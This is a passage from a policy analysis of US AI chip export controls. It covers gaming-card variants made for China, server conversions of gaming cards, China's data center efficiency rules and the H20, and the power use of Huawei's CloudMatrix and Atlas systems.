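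A 27 percent gain in decoding would let an operator produce the same number of tokens with 21 percent fewer servers. If the gain comes from an additional 1,200 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the faster memory adds about 48 watts per chip, at an assumed 5 picojoules per bit. If each server otherwise draws 7.8 kilowatts, the estimate for an eight-chip H20 server, the site would use about 17 percent less power for decoding.

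For prefill, however, an operator using the quarter-arithmetic design needs 3.25 times as many chips to reach the same speed. If the parts of an eight-chip server other than the chips draw 4.6 kilowatts, the site would draw nearly twice as much power as one with 7.8-kilowatt servers, even if the export chips used no electricity. A larger die makes each chip easier to cool by spreading the heat over more silicon, but it doesn't help the site much because the building still has to remove the same amount of heat.

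Zhang and colleagues include the links between four or eight chips but do not model larger networks, so their study also doesn't settle how chips perform in large groups. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compares AI chips with and without the time they spend communicating, and the ranking changes. Groq's chips, which rely on fast on-chip memory, are among the best at decoding when communication time is ignored, but not when it is included. A model with 70 billion weights needs between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the type. A rule that accurately predicts the speed of one chip could therefore give the wrong speed for the system a buyer builds.

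Feature limits also share a weakness with the limits they would supplement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls cannot by themselves prevent a buyer from combining many weaker chips. Training depends more on the combined speed of all the chips than on the speed of any one, and Ning and Wentzlaff's predictions are for running models, not training them.

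## Graphics cards and the "data center" label

The 2023 rule already separates gaming chips from AI chips by whether they are "designed or marketed" for data centers rather than by their circuits, although every other test in the entry is a measurement.

### Two sets of limits

For a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centers, the only threshold is a TPP of 4,800. The table shows how the 2023 rule treats sales of each kind of chip to China.

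| TPP and performance density | Data center chip | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | license, presumption of denial | notification |
| TPP of 1,600 to under 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | license, presumption of denial | nothing under 3A090 |
| Lower combinations in 3A090.b | notification | nothing under 3A090 |

The difference has narrowed since January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted case-by-case review for many of the data center chips in the first two rows, though these chips still need a license.

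The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it added the exemption to keep its limits from covering more and more consumer chips over time. Without the exemption, the limits would already have covered some. The RTX 4070, a gaming card that NVIDIA launched in 2023 for $599, has a TPP of about 1,860 on a die of 295 square millimeters. Its density of 6.3 would have put it in the strictest part of the entry, along with the H100. But BIS was not sure its distinction was a good one, and asked the public how to define non-data-center chips more specifically.

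The notification procedure is a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). Before the first shipment, the exporter files a notice with the chip's TPP, its density, and a data sheet or other evidence of how the maker markets it. By December 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security also required the memory bandwidth and asked exporters, including those of gaming cards, whether the chips would go into a computing cluster and what the cluster's aggregate TPP would be.

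After receiving a notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still require a license because of the quantity, the buyer or the intended use, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). Each notice may name only one end user, and a distributor may not be a party to it. These rules suit a company buying 500 cards for its own offices, but gaming cards normally reach customers through distributors and shops. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, far too few to cover individual gamers. However, resale within China does not require a new notice.

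### The RTX 4090 and the 4090 D

The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card when the rule came out, performs about 661 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 5,285, or 10 percent above the threshold. In late December 2023, NVIDIA introduced the RTX 4090 D for China. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications to compare these cards with their successors.

| | 4090 | 4090 D | 5090 | 5090 D | 5090 D V2 |
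|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 16,384 | 14,592 | 21,760 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| TPP | 5,285 | 4,707 | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 24 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,008 | 1,008 | 1,792 | 1,792 | 1,344 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 450 | 425 | 575 | 575 | 575 |

For the Chinese version of the RTX 4090, NVIDIA switched off 11 percent of the cores, which brought the TPP 2 percent below the limit. Maximum power fell by less than 6 percent. It takes 1,123 of the Chinese cards to match the arithmetic throughput of 1,000 original cards, and they draw up to 477 kilowatts instead of 450. Memory size and speed stayed the same, so decoding for a single user should be about as fast as on the original.

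### The 5090 versions

The next generation needed a much larger cut. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* gives AI speeds of 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 trillion for the first Chinese version, the 5090 D. These are 4-bit speeds with sparsity, so halving them and multiplying by four gives the TPPs in the table. The 5090 D's TPP is 1 percent below the limit.

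This time, for the version of the RTX 5090 sold in China, NVIDIA left all the cores enabled and limited only their speed at AI arithmetic. The power rating did not change, so matching the AI arithmetic speed of 1,000 standard RTX 5090s takes 1,411 of the Chinese cards and 41 percent more power.

In 2025, NVIDIA reportedly told its partners to stop shipping the 5090 D. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* attributed the halt to new US restrictions, while Wccftech's *NVIDIA reportedly prepares for a ban on the GeForce RTX 5090D* relayed a claim from a Chinese forum that it was a precaution. In August 2025, NVIDIA released the 5090 D V2, with 25% less memory and 25% less memory bandwidth. The suggested price stayed at $2,295, according to DLCompare's *Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 launches in China with reduced specs*. Memory was presumably the problem, since NVIDIA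 did not change the cores.

The cuts to the V2 mattered mainly for AI, and it is still close to the original for games. Воробьев (2026) tested an Inno3D model in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* and found it about 5 percent slower than the 5090 at high resolutions and no slower otherwise.

The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that China stopped granting import permits for the V2 on May 15, 2026. Beijing had also been telling its largest AI companies to stop buying NVIDIA processors. But in June, the Chinese card maker Colorful said that China had never banned the V2 and launched a new model of it, according to *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026). Colorful has an interest in reassuring its customers, but customs had published no formal notice when The Next Web wrote,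 so it is unclear whether new V2s can still enter China. The full RTX 5090 still requires a notification.

### From gaming card to server card

Chinese buyers also put gaming cards in data centers. Gupta and colleagues cite reports of companies using the RTX 3090 and 4090 for AI, and The Next Web reported that AI buyers installed the V2 in racks to train and run models. Jon Peddie Research, in *Second best not good enough says China*, considers the V2's memory too limited for serious work of either kind. Both may be right, since buyers without better chips may settle for the V2.

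A gaming card does not fit well in a server. Воробьев's card is 33 centimeters long and takes up three expansion slots, each about 2 centimeters wide. Eight such cards side by side would be 49 centimeters wide, slightly wider than a standard rack. The cards' fans also need open space in front and blow much of the hot air back into the case.

Workshops therefore rebuild the cards. They unsolder the GPU and memory chips and move them to a new circuit board, often with room for memory on both sides. The 4090 has 12 memory chips of 2 gigabytes each, so doubling the number to 24 gives 48 gigabytes. The bandwidth stays the same because the added chips share the existing connections. The workshops also fit a blower, a cooler whose single fan pushes air along the card and out of the back of the machine. The card then takes up two slots, so eight fit in 33 centimeters. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI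 GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from dead boards and modify them by hand.

Sellers have also advertised RTX 5090s with 96 gigabytes of memory, three times the normal amount. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reports that one was listed for less than $4,000. There are reasons to doubt these listings. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) describes another such card with 16 memory chips of 3 gigabytes each, which makes only 48 gigabytes unless there are 16 more on the back. A specialist called VIK-on thought the card was really based on an RTX Pro 6000, a professional model that comes with 96 gigabytes and costs at least €16,500.

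### Heat, racks and missing links

Fitting a card into two slots concentrates its heat. A two-slot 4090 produces up to 225 watts per slot, and a 5090 about 288. NVIDIA's L40S, a server card with the same kind of die as the 4090, produces 175 watts per slot. Even the three-slot cooler on Воробьев's card had to run very loudly to keep it cool. An operator can lower the cards' power limit in software, but this slows them somewhat.

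Gupta and colleagues note that eight power-hungry GPUs generally fit in a server 2 or 4 rack units high (9 or 18 centimeters). Assuming the other parts of the server draw 1.4 kilowatts, a server with eight 4090s draws 5 kilowatts. A standard rack has room for ten of the taller servers, but they would draw 50 kilowatts, more than the 40.8 kilowatts drawn by a rack with four H100 servers. Cooling therefore limits the number of servers before space does.

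On paper, such servers make good use of a building's power. The table compares three kinds of chip, each filling the same air-cooled 1-megawatt hall.

| | H100 | H20 | 4090 D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 63 | 82 | 133 |
| Chips | 504 | 656 | 1,064 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 499 | 97 | 313 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,690 | 2,620 | 1,070 |
| Total memory (terabytes) | 40 | 63 | 26 |

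The gaming cards have over three times the H20's arithmetic speed for the same power. But the 4090 D reaches this speed only when it adds up products at 16-bit precision. Training normally adds them up at 32-bit precision, which makes the card half as fast, though the hall still reaches about 156 petaflops.

The links between cards are a bigger problem. The 4090 has no NVLink, and its PCI Express connection carries 32 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the H20's NVLink carries 450. In the earlier example of eight chips sharing one layer, the 4090 Ds would need 2.8 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 7.3 for the communication. The total of 10.1 milliseconds is longer than the H20's 6.1, although the H20 does arithmetic only half as fast.

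Even that assumes direct transfers between cards. NVIDIA's drivers block these on gaming models, so data has to pass through the server's general-purpose processor instead. In 2024, the American startup Tiny Corp. released a modified driver that allows direct transfers on the 4090, which showed that the hardware could already make them, but no driver can add NVLink.

These machines are therefore best at work that needs little communication between cards. A model with 30 billion weights at 8 bits each fits on a converted 48-gigabyte card, which can produce at most about 34 tokens per second for one user. Eight cards can each run their own copy without exchanging data. The machines are also well suited to training small models and generating images.

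Pipeline parallelism, which divides a model's layers among the cards, makes larger models possible. A 671-gigabyte model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, needs four servers with ordinary 24-gigabyte cards or two with converted ones, so the conversion halves the power needed to hold the model from 20 kilowatts to 10. A single H20 server holds the model at 7.8 kilowatts and decodes faster.

### Server processors that cross the limits

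The label can also make the controls too broad. CSET reviewed over 900 AI chip products and found that the limits cover some general-purpose server processors (CPUs), which BIS probably did not intend. Tesla's D1 chip and three processors by the American company Tachyum may need a full license for export to China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon processors may need a notification.

Makers have sped up AI work on these processors by adding units for multiplying matrices, which avoids moving data to a separate AI chip and makes programming easier. Whether such a processor is controlled can then depend on which advertised clock rate is used to calculate its TPP. Intel's 64-core Xeon Platinum 8592+ performs 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each cycle. With all cores at their boosted rate of 2.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is about 3,040. Its two dies measure about 1,526 square millimeters, so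 its density is 2.0 and it falls under 3A090.b. At its base rate of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP would be about 1,990, and it would fall outside the entry. CSET uses the boosted rate but asks BIS to settle which rate applies.

CSET expects Intel and AMD to disable the matrix units in the CPUs they sell to China, as NVIDIA did with some of its cores. It also worries that the controls will push Chinese buyers toward domestic processors. China accounted for 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023. But if these CPUs were exempt, Chinese companies could run finished models on them and keep their scarce AI chips for training.

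### The same die under different names

The export rules for cards that use AD102, the die in the 4090, depend heavily on the label. The L40S, a data center card with a TPP of about 5,860, needs a license for China, while the 4090 needs only a notification and the 4090 D needs neither. If NVIDIA advertised the 4090 D for data centers, the card's density of 7.7 would put it in the strictest part of the entry. The L20, the data center card for China that reportedly uses the same die, has a TPP of only 1,912, and the 4090 D is allowed two and a half times as much because it is sold for games.

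BIS can reasonably defend the label. Most people who buy gaming cards want to play games, and without the label the limit would have covered even a midrange card like the RTX 4070. Gaming cards also remain poor substitutes for data center chips in large training runs, which were BIS's main concern in 2023. But the label is based on how the maker plans for a chip to be used, and a workshop in China can change that use after the sale.

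The supercomputer rule covers part of the gap because it doesn't depend on the "data center" label. About 2,720 4090 D cards together reach its 32-bit threshold. But the rule depends on whether the seller knows the cards are for a supercomputer, and a shop selling single cards rarely does.

The label also does not protect gamers from competing with AI companies for graphics cards. The cheapest American listings for the RTX 5090 were above $5,000 in September, compared with a launch price of $1,999, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). In October, the American retailer Micro Center began asking buyers of the 5090 for identification and a declaration that they would not export it. The declaration follows federal guidance on diversion but does not appear to be a legal requirement, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX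 5090 buyers for ID* (2026).

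## China's efficiency rules and clusters that use more power

US export limits do not depend on how much electricity a chip uses. China's government regulates the electricity use of data centers, and in March 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to meet the US limits, did not comply with China's rules.

The newspaper had seen documents from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. According to *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*, Harici's retelling of the story, the agency had advised companies to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements when building or expanding data centers. It had introduced the requirements in 2024 without any press coverage.

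### What the Chinese rules measure

The published part of the policy is the Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a July 2024 action plan for greener data centers. By the end of 2025, new and expanded large data centers were supposed to have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or less, and those in the national computing hubs 1.2 or less. They were also supposed to use servers that reach at least the "energy-saving" level of China's server standards. The National Development and Reform Commission's *关于发布《重点用能产品设备能效先进水平、节能水平和准入水平（2024年版）》的通知* (2024) defines three efficiency levels for common equipment, of which "energy-saving" is the middle one, and added servers and data centers to the equipment covered.

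The PUE target cannot have excluded the H20, because PUE measures only a facility's overhead, not how much computing a chip does with the power it receives. Yet PUE is the metric inspectors calculate under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), the official handbook for data center energy inspections.

The server standard probably didn't apply to the H20 either. It covers general-purpose servers with one or two central processors, and Uptime Institute's *China* (2025) lists high-performance systems among the exclusions. The draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *服务器能效限定值及能效等级* (2023), also excluded some servers that rely on accelerators. The requirement that the H20 failed was therefore most likely in the documents the *Financial Times* saw. The news stories based on its report give no numerical threshold, so they don't show how far the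 H20 fell short.

### Why the H20 failed

The H20 does badly on the obvious measure of a chip's efficiency, arithmetic speed divided by power. The slide that Tom's Hardware published lists it at 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and 400 watts, which is 0.37 trillion operations per second for each watt. The figure is 1.41 trillion for the H100 and 0.78 trillion for the older A100. Huawei's first Ascend 910, from 2019, gets 0.83 trillion, based on the speed and power in *绿色低碳数据中心*, a 2026 paper by Danfoss, a Danish maker of cooling equipment.

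A data center chip that uses the H100's die must perform fewer than 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second to stay outside the 2023 American export control entry. Because this limits the chip's performance, NVIDIA could meet a Chinese minimum for performance per watt only by reducing the chip's power use.

If the minimum were 0.5 (an invented figure), the H20 would have to draw at most 296 watts, 104 fewer than it does now. At an assumed 5 picojoules per bit, reading memory at full speed takes about 160 of its 400 watts. NVIDIA could save the 104 watts by cutting memory bandwidth from 4,000 to 1,400 gigabytes per second. The chip would then meet the minimum, but decoding, the reason to buy it, would be much slower than on an H100.

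NVIDIA prepared a modified H20 that would meet the requirements. Harici does not describe the changes but reports that they would probably have made the chip less competitive, which fits this arithmetic.

The H20 would have done better if the Chinese agency had measured memory bandwidth per watt. It can read 10 gigabytes per second from memory for each watt of its rated power, about twice as much as the H100. The H20 is therefore very efficient at generating answers, even though it is very inefficient at processing prompts.

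### How strictly the authorities applied the requirements

Regulators did not apply the rules strictly at first. The *Financial Times* reported that they had been quietly discouraging Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent from buying H20s for months, but sales remained strong. The rules also applied only to new construction and expansions, so some companies replaced older chips in existing data centers with H20s. A company that broke the rules risked an inspection and a fine.

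TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing's New Green Rules* (2025) reports that two Intel chips, the HL328 and HL388, also failed to meet the requirements. Intel sold few of them in China, so the failure had little commercial effect, but it suggests that the agency had not written the requirements for NVIDIA alone.

NVIDIA had more to lose because China accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13 percent, of its revenue in fiscal year 2025. It tried to arrange a meeting with the agency's chair, Zheng Shanjie. In a statement that Quartz reproduced, it also asked the U.S. government to change export policy so that American companies could offer "the most energy-efficient products possible."

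Saving electricity may not have been Beijing's main purpose. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that regulators were steering AI companies away from the H20, and Chinese chipmakers' share prices benefited. In August 2025, after the United States had stopped H20 sales and then agreed to allow them again, the Chinese authorities sent out new notices discouraging its use. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the notices were strongest about work for the government or national security. DW dates an effective Chinese ban on the H20 from that month. The efficiency requirement gave officials a sound technical objection to a chip they seem to have wanted out of the country anyway.

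General enforcement of the data center rules has continued. In 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization included computing facilities in its energy inspections, along with steel mills and refineries, and told operators to report on their own compliance by September 11.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Harici's story names Huawei as the domestic rival likely to gain from the requirements. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published the following month, describes a Huawei system that uses about four times as much power as its American competitor.

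The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Twelve of its 16 racks hold 32 chips each, and the four in the middle hold the switches. Patel and colleagues compared it with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Each 910C has about a third of a Blackwell chip's arithmetic speed, but the CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips.

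In the table, the totals for the two large systems come from Patel and colleagues' ratios and per-chip figures from the research group Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues put the power ratio at 4.1, and the kilowatt figures assume that the NVIDIA rack draws 130 kilowatts. The H20 column uses the estimate of 7.8 kilowatts for a server with eight chips.

| | H20 server | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
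| Chips | 8 | 72 | 384 |
| Dense 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 1.2 | 180 | 300 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 0.8 | 14 | 49 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 32 | 576 | 1,229 |
| Link speed per chip, each direction (gigabytes per second) | 450 | 900 | 400 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 7.8 | 130 | 530 |
| 16-bit speed per watt (trillion operations per second) | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Memory bandwidth per watt (gigabytes per second) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

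Patel and colleagues describe the CloudMatrix as almost twice as fast as the NVIDIA rack, but their power figures imply that it is about 1.6 times as fast. It uses 2.5 times as much power for the same amount of computation.

Per watt, Huawei's CloudMatrix does almost four times as much arithmetic as a server full of H20s. If every chip ran at the same share of its peak speed, training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 4.9 gigawatt-hours on a CloudMatrix, compared with 18 on H20s. On paper, a Chinese company training a model with a fixed power supply was better off with Huawei's chips than with the best ones NVIDIA could freely sell it.

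### Links made of light

Huawei put much of its effort into the links between chips. At the speeds these links run, electrical signals in copper cable fade within a few meters. NVIDIA therefore packs its 72 chips into one rack and connects them with copper. Huawei's 384 chips produce too much heat for one rack, so Huawei had to spread them across several racks and connect them with optical fiber. Each link needs a transceiver at both ends to turn electrical signals into light and back.

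A CloudMatrix needs 6,912 of these transceivers, or 18 per chip. At an assumed 7 watts each, they draw about 48 kilowatts, 9 percent of the system's power. They also cost money and fail. NVIDIA announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production, and Patel and colleagues blame its price, its power use and the unreliability of so many transceivers. (They describe the CloudMatrix as entirely optical, whereas Epoch AI reports copper inside the racks and fiber between them.)

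Huawei's 910C has less than half the link speed of each chip in NVIDIA's NVL72, but its links are faster relative to its computing speed. The 910C performs about 980 operations in the time it takes to move one byte over its links, counting both directions, compared with about 1,400 for the NVL72's chips and almost 2,500 for the H800.

The large group is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models. On H800s, the network between servers limited each user of DeepSeek-V3 to a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second. A CloudMatrix can fit the whole deployment on a network that is eight times as fast per chip, which raises the maximum to about 540 by the same calculation. Computing and memory would limit the speed well before that, so the network would no longer be the main obstacle.

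### Heat and space

A rack that produces 130 kilowatts of heat, like the NVL72, needs liquid cooling. The CloudMatrix produces four times as much heat in total but spreads it over 16 racks, an average of 33 kilowatts per rack. If the twelve racks with chips produced all of the heat, they would average at most 44 kilowatts each. That is about as much as a rack of four H100 servers. According to Danfoss, racks in Chinese AI data centers currently range from 20 to 40 kilowatts, so many existing rooms could hold the system without a new kind of cooling, though fans would have to move about 2,300 cubic meters of air per minute.

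Larger chip packages need more room in racks and more floor space in the building, as Asia Business Daily points out. The 1-megawatt hall used as an example in earlier sections has about 714 kilowatts for computing equipment. That could run either one CloudMatrix, which provides 300 petaflops, or five NVL72 racks, which together provide about 900.

### The Atlas SuperPoDs

Huawei has since planned much larger clusters. It scheduled the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips, for the last quarter of 2026, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488, for a year later.

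The new system's chip, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 8,000, down from about 12,500 for the 910C at its speed in the CloudMatrix. Epoch AI attributes the drop to smaller dies, as Huawei replaced two of roughly 665 square millimeters with two of roughly 400. Huawei used to get many of its dies from TSMC and now depends mostly on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, where large dies more often contain defects.

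Huawei cannot get enough HBM for all its chips, so it has divided the work between two versions of the 950. The 950PR, for prefill, has a memory bandwidth of only 1,600 gigabytes per second, half the 910C's. The 950DT, for decoding and other work that depends on memory, has 4,000. Engineers elsewhere have proposed dividing the work between two kinds of chip for efficiency.

In 4-bit speed, the measure that most favors NVIDIA's current products, 8,192 Ascend 950 chips equal about 17 NVIDIA racks of the B300 generation, with 1,214 chips. The full Huawei system would draw about 11 megawatts if each Ascend 950 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the network, as a 910C does in the CloudMatrix. The 17 NVIDIA racks would draw 2.4 megawatts, assuming 140 kilowatts each. The Ascend 950's smaller dies may lower Huawei's figure considerably.

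A system of this size also loses the CloudMatrix's best property, that every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei instead arranges the chips in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Each chip can send data into the network at the advertised 1,000 gigabytes per second, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared connections that may be congested. Programmers therefore have to keep most of the traffic between neighboring chips, and Huawei's software is much less mature than NVIDIA's. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, could not complete a run, and went back to NVIDIA chips.

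NVIDIA's chips are also becoming more efficient. The company advertises 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt for its new Rubin generation as for Blackwell. Huawei, by contrast, will have to get most of its planned performance gains from larger packages with more silicon, which does little for efficiency.

### Cheaper electricity for domestic chips

Companies complained about their electricity bills as Beijing pushed them toward domestic chips. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have many data centers, responded with subsidies that cut bills by up to half, according to Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy*. Data centers with foreign chips do not qualify for the subsidies.

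Zuhair, in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency*, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that Chinese chips were 30 to 50 percent less power efficient than the H20, which had failed the efficiency requirement earlier the same year.

The two reports can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. The CloudMatrix does far more arithmetic per watt than an H20 server, but its memory bandwidth per watt is 44 percent worse, which is within the reported range. Companies that mostly use their chips to answer questions would see the effect of the lower bandwidth per watt on their electricity bills. If the planning agency based its requirement on arithmetic per watt, the requirement would have favored the CloudMatrix.

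A chip that is 50 percent less efficient uses twice as much electricity for the same work, so halving the electricity price exactly cancels the extra cost. If the chip is only 30 percent less efficient, halving the price more than cancels the extra cost. However, the savings are small compared with the price of the hardware. At 1.4 kilowatts, a PUE of 1.25 and an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 910C uses about $900 of electricity a year. The subsidy saves its owner up to $450 of that, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for a 950DT. The subsidy also pays only for electricity, so an operator whose chips are 50 percent less efficient still needs twice the grid connection, transformers and cooling for the same work.

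These discounts are hard to reconcile with the July 2024 action plan, which ordered a clean-up of local electricity discounts for energy-intensive industries and proposed charging inefficient data centers more. But the same plan directed local authorities to speed up energy reviews and secure power for AI data centers of national importance. The three provinces put replacing foreign chips ahead of saving energy when the two goals conflicted.

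### Power, location or chips

China can run clusters that use more power because it has plenty of electricity. According to Danfoss, it used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, over twice as much as the United States, and added 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity that year. New data centers in the United States wait one to three years on average for a grid connection. Patel and colleagues conclude that China's AI industry is short of chips but not of power. Adamson, Khan and colleagues agree in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, and call access to large numbers of advanced chips America's main advantage.

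Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If each used as much power as a 910C in a CloudMatrix, together they would need about 2.6 gigawatts including cooling, or 23 billion kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous use. That is roughly 0.2 percent of China's electricity. Even if the chips used twice as much power, they would need only about 0.4 percent.

The same 1.5 million chips have the arithmetic speed of about 880,000 H100s. NVIDIA's 2026 production, which Epoch AI puts at 5.9 million chips, equals 23 million H100s. Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's output. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028.

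*How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) gives estimates of Chinese data centers' share of national electricity consumption that range from 0.9 to 2.7 percent. Any of these would be manageable for the country as a whole, but some places have much less room for more demand. Danfoss estimates that data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity in some of the cities that China has designated as computing hubs. A cluster of 100,000 910Cs, about the scale of the largest American training clusters in early 2025, would need some 170 megawatts at one site.

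Location is also a difficulty, because most wind and solar farms are in the north and west, while most customers are in the southeast. Ye says renewable power is hard to trade between provinces because output varies and long-distance transmission is expensive. The government therefore wants training and other work that can tolerate delay to move west, where the electricity is, while eastern data centers handle requests that need a quick answer. But the dry western regions are short of the water that many cooling systems use. The International Energy Agency, which Ye cites, also says most data centers are still in the east, where coal supplies about 70 percent of the electricity. So the extra power that Huawei's systems need does little to slow China's growth but adds a good deal to its emissions.

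Chips are therefore the main limit for now. Power could become one in particular cities, or nationally if chip output rose many times over.

### Which limits caused the extra power use

Performance limits on chips account for only part of this extra consumption, because the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment, memory and Huawei itself.

The H20's inefficiency at arithmetic is purely an effect of the chip limits, since NVIDIA had access to the best factories.

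The chip limits explain part of the demand for the 910C, because they kept Chinese companies from buying Blackwell systems, which would have done the same work with less than half the power. The limits do not explain why the 910C needs so much power, and neither do SMIC's shortcomings, at least for the early production. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained contained dies made by TSMC on its 7-nanometer process. They say Huawei, which was not allowed to buy these dies, got about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The rules against supplying Huawei, which are separate from the performance thresholds, kept it from openly ordering chips on TSMC's newer and more efficient processes.

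Comparing two NVIDIA chips gives a rough idea of how much an older process matters. The A100 is also a 7-nanometer TSMC chip, and the H100, made on a process closely related to Blackwell's, does 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt. Some of that gain came from better design, so the older process may account for a factor of up to 1.8 in the 2.5-fold gap between the CloudMatrix and the NVL72. That leaves a factor of at least 1.4 for chip design, optical links and everything else.

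For the Ascend 950, the equipment limits matter more. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that SMIC reached 7 nanometers with older machines by splitting each pattern into several exposures. The extra steps add cost and more chances for error. SemiAnalysis names export controls as one cause of SMIC's poor yields. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half the density of the process NVIDIA uses for Rubin. The controls on HBM, which took effect in December 2024, are why the 950PR has slow memory.

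Beijing's own decisions also affect power use. Since August 2025, Beijing has rejected a chip that uses less power for decoding than Huawei's, and provinces have paid companies to use the less efficient Huawei chip.

### Counting performance per watt

NVIDIA's statement raises the possibility of writing efficiency into the export rules. The United States could restrict efficiency too, by requiring a license for chips above a certain speed per watt. Or it could treat efficient chips more leniently, so that buyers waste less electricity.

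The case for a ceiling is that efficiency determines how much computing fits in one building. Efficiency is also where NVIDIA is furthest ahead and where China, without the best manufacturing equipment, will find it hardest to catch up.

A chip's efficiency varies with its clock rate and voltage, which complicates efficiency rules. Its arithmetic circuits use power roughly in proportion to the clock rate multiplied by the square of the voltage, and they can run at a lower voltage when the clock is slower. If voltage falls in proportion to the clock rate, the power these circuits use falls with the cube of the clock rate, while speed falls only in proportion to it. Memory, links and other parts still draw about the same power.

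Take an invented chip that performs 200 trillion operations per second at 400 watts, of which the arithmetic circuits use 300.

| Clock rate | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Power (watts) | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 160 | 254 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 120 | 165 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 80 | 119 | 0.67 |

Suppose chips need a license at 0.6 or more. The maker sells this one at its full clock rate, with an efficiency of 0.50, and needs none. The buyer then lowers the clock to 60 percent and has a chip with an efficiency of 0.73. Instead of 1,000 chips drawing 400 kilowatts, the buyer needs 1,667 drawing 275 for the same total speed. (Real chips stop working if the voltage drops too far, so the gain would usually be smaller.)

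BIS dealt with a similar trick in 2022, when it covered chips "programmable to have" fast links. It could likewise count a chip's best efficiency at any setting. But brochures don't list that number, so someone would have to measure it for an agreed task, and chips of the same model differ in the voltage they need. A maker could also lock the clock and voltage, but then BIS would have to judge how hard the lock is to break. Companies want to advertise high speeds, which helps the regulator when the limit is on TPP, but a ceiling on efficiency would give them a reason to print a higher power rating than the chip needs.

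A ceiling would also do little against China in particular. A buyer with plenty of electricity and too few chips has no reason to slow its chips down to save power, and would accept a fast, wasteful chip. IFP argues that once buyers can connect many chips, performance per dollar matters most. At the prices above, electricity is a small part of the cost.

Under the lenient approach, BIS would have to allow more arithmetic, which it set out to prevent, to make a chip like the H20 reasonably efficient. The present limits already allow some power savings at the same TPP. The density threshold pushes makers toward large dies, and they could fill these with many arithmetic units running at a low clock rate instead of switching most of the units off. But this would not save much in a chip like the H20, because memory and links use a large part of the power.

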